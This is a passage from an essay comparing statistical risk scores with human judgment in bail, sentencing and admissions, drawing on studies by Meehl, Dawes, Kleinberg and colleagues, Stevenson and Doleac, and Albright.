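People use proxies too, and discrimination law also covers decisions they make without software. In 2017 a defence lawyer pressed a New York judge to set bail using only the factors in the state's statute. The judge replied that sometimes, after staring at someone, "you get a sense that this defendant is just going to take a hike". *Open the Jail Cell Doors, HAL* (2018), an article by a lawyer who worked on the case, quotes the remark from the transcript. The judge was using something about the defendant's looks or manner as a proxy for the risk of flight, and perhaps could not have said what it was.

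### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the judgment of trained staff with a simple formula for predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula was at least as accurate as the staff.

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. In one example, a committee at the University of Oregon had rated applicants to a graduate programme. Its ratings correlated at only 0.19 with professors' ratings of the same students a few years later. Dawes took each student's grades, entrance test scores and quality of previous college, put them on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The total correlated at 0.48 with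 the later ratings. Even a formula that imitated the committee did slightly better than it, at 0.25.

The usual explanation is that a formula always gives grades the same weight, while someone who reads 100 files may give them a lot of weight in one and little in the next, for reasons unrelated to the applicants. This consistency helps in combining facts, but people still have to choose the facts and decide how to record them, and Rotterdam's fraud score first went wrong at that stage. The professors' later ratings were also only a proxy for success, so a formula that shared their prejudices would have looked more accurate.

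Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Allegheny's call workers could hear facts of this kind over the phone, but it is hard to tell such facts from hunches like the New York judge's.

### The bail study

The best-known modern comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which used the records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its model predicted who would miss a court date, the risk that judges had to consider under state law. The inputs were the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

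Nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges detained would have come to court, a problem called selective labels. To address it, the researchers used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges released more people than others.

For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss court, while a strict judge releases 80, 15 of whom miss court. The model could then detain the ten defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. Because the judge released them, the records show whether each of those ten missed court. If six did, the model would match the strict judge's release rate with 12 missed court dates instead of 15.

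This method doesn't work for people whom even lenient judges detain. To simulate decisions for the whole city, the researchers assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, then tested how the results changed if the detained ones were riskier than they looked.

In the simulation, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Racial disparities in jailing could fall at the same time. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. A model that imitated the judges also did better than the judges, much as in Dawes's example. This suggests that what judges noticed in the courtroom often misled them.

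People often quote the 25% as a reduction in crime, because the paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missing court. That label doesn't depend on whom the police choose to arrest, but it covers both people who fled the state and people who couldn't get time off work. The simulation also left out judges, who make the decision in real courts.

### Whose proxies can be changed?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by three of the bail researchers, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, makes a different argument for software, that its bias can be easier to find and correct. A manager who turns down a woman can hide the reason or be unaware of it. Investigators with access to a program can find out which outcome it predicts and which inputs it uses, then change one input and run it again. The program's owner can then correct any fault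 they find for all future cases.

For example, the developer of the hospital software that predicted cost could test a different target on existing records. Retraining thousands of doctors who had fallen into the same habit would take longer. The argument explicitly depends on the law requiring owners to keep the relevant records and let investigators see them.

### What prediction leaves out

Andrew Selbst and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that developers draw the boundary of the system in the wrong place. For example, they test whether a risk score is fair but don't examine what judges do with it. Developers may also move a tool to a place with different customs, or reduce fairness to a formula when the people affected need to be able to argue about it. They may overlook how the tool changes the behaviour of people around it, or never ask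 whether the problem needed software.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, is about systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. The paper lists seven flaws and finds them in all eight of the applications it examines closely. One is a mismatch between the prediction target and the real goal. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a model may correctly predict that a defendant will miss court without showing whether jail or a bus ticket is the better response. Because these flaws are hard to remove by redesign, the researchers want the burden to be on developers to show that such a system does no harm.

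Much of this criticism applies to people too. The New York judge also predicted an individual's future from a proxy, with less data, and decided on that basis. The argument is therefore a stronger case against basing decisions on predictions than for leaving the predictions to people.

One distinctive weakness of software is that a single program repeats the same error in every case. For example, 10,000 good applicants might each apply to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, only about three applicants will be rejected everywhere. If all five employers use the same program and give it the same information, 2,000 will be. There are 10,000 wrong rejections either way, but in the second case they all fall on the same 2,000 people.

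Human errors are rarely independent, because managers can share a prejudice. A shared error is easier to correct when it is in a program that everyone uses. For example, a single ban ended the use of the kidney formula's race multiplier across the national transplant waiting list.

### What judges do with risk scores

Decision support combines people and programs, so its results depend on how people respond to the software. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep many low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Defendants who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore it.

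People just below the cut-off are almost the same as people just above it, so a difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the score, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

The researchers also compared offences that the score covered with offences it didn't, before and after the score was introduced. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not fall, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and over time they seemed to use the scores less.

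One reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so the score rated them as riskier, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the study compares defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Those under 23 received sentences nearly a quarter shorter than older defendants. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others.

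The same freedom to depart from the score therefore protected one group and harmed another. After courts began using the score, young defendants' likelihood of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities changed, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. Racial disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

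These findings weaken the bail study's case for software. If judges release risky young defendants out of mercy, a comparison that counts only missed court dates will record that mercy as a mistake. Bail law is supposed to exclude such motives, but Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges' reluctance to jail teenagers affects bail too.

Virginia's score was also weak. Its AU-ROC for a new felony conviction within three years was 0.579, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers built a more complex model with many more inputs, including race, which reached only 0.591. The simple score did almost as well as the complex model, as Dawes would have expected, and neither predicted well, as Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan would have expected. Tools that cover a wider mix of offenders often get higher figures because the comparisons are easier.

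Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone whose score was low or moderate. The scoring method stayed the same, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. It used high-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation, as the comparison group.

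The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released this way. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

About three-quarters of the difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions. Such a pattern can produce a racial gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently, as in this invented example of low-risk defendants in two counties:

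| | County 1 | County 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 950 | 500 | 1,450 |
| Black defendants | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Released without money bail, either race | 50% | 30% | – |
| White defendants released this way | 475 | 150 | 625 (43%) |
| Black defendants released this way | 25 | 150 | 175 (32%) |

It is unclear why the judges differed. The link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural. Albright suggests that judges follow a lenient recommendation partly because it protects them from blame if the defendant commits another crime, and that they may expect less protection in racially mixed places. Albright (2025) later estimated the overall effect more cautiously, as a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off. The new abstract doesn't mention race.

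Judges in both states often overrode their tools. In Kentucky, a judge only had to give a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk". Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the state's release rate rose by 4 percentage points after the reform, whereas full adherence would have raised it by 37. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a reoffending score, objects that many researchers assume without evidence that officials rely on such tools uncritically. Experiments on automation bias give some support to the assumption, but most of their participants were not judges with their own aims and an election to win.

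### What the two sides disagree about

Supporters of software tend to discuss cases in which someone can measure the right target, while critics discuss cases in which nobody can. Better targets reduced bias when records of them existed, as with chronic illness and patients' reports of knee pain. Courts can record whether a released defendant appears in court, but they have no record of crimes the police never hear about. How much a young offender is to blame isn't a future event, so more data wouldn't help a model predict it. Meehl's and Dawes's results apply to outcomes that someone can record, so they don't show that a formula would judge blame better than a person.

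Software is easier to inspect than a mind only when the software's owner cooperates or a court forces the owner to. Kentucky's tool was a checklist with published weights, so Albright could reconstruct defendants' exact scores even though the court data contained only "low", "moderate" or "high". Rotterdam and SCHUFA, however, withheld information that outsiders needed to check their scores.

People are also easier to audit than the argument implies. Albright found the unequal pattern in Kentucky from court records, without knowing what any judge was thinking. But nobody can change a defendant's race and have the same judge decide the case afresh, whereas the journalists could change a person's sex in the data given to Rotterdam's model and run it again.

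The remaining dispute is about what to compare the software with. The bail study is strong evidence that the model does better than judges currently do, at least on the outcome the study measured. Critics such as Selbst and colleagues would also compare the model with other policies. Before Kentucky's reform, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail. For the reform, the legislature chose a cut-off that recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants. Decisions changed although the predictions had not improved, so the change was mostly due to the policy.

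Some policies need no prediction about individuals. In *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah report two field studies of New Yorkers with a summons for a low-level offence. A clearer summons form reduced missed court dates by 13%, and text-message reminders by 21%. These people were not facing bail decisions, so the effect could differ for defendants accused of serious crimes. A reminder costs very little, and a court can send one to everybody without deciding who looks likely to flee.
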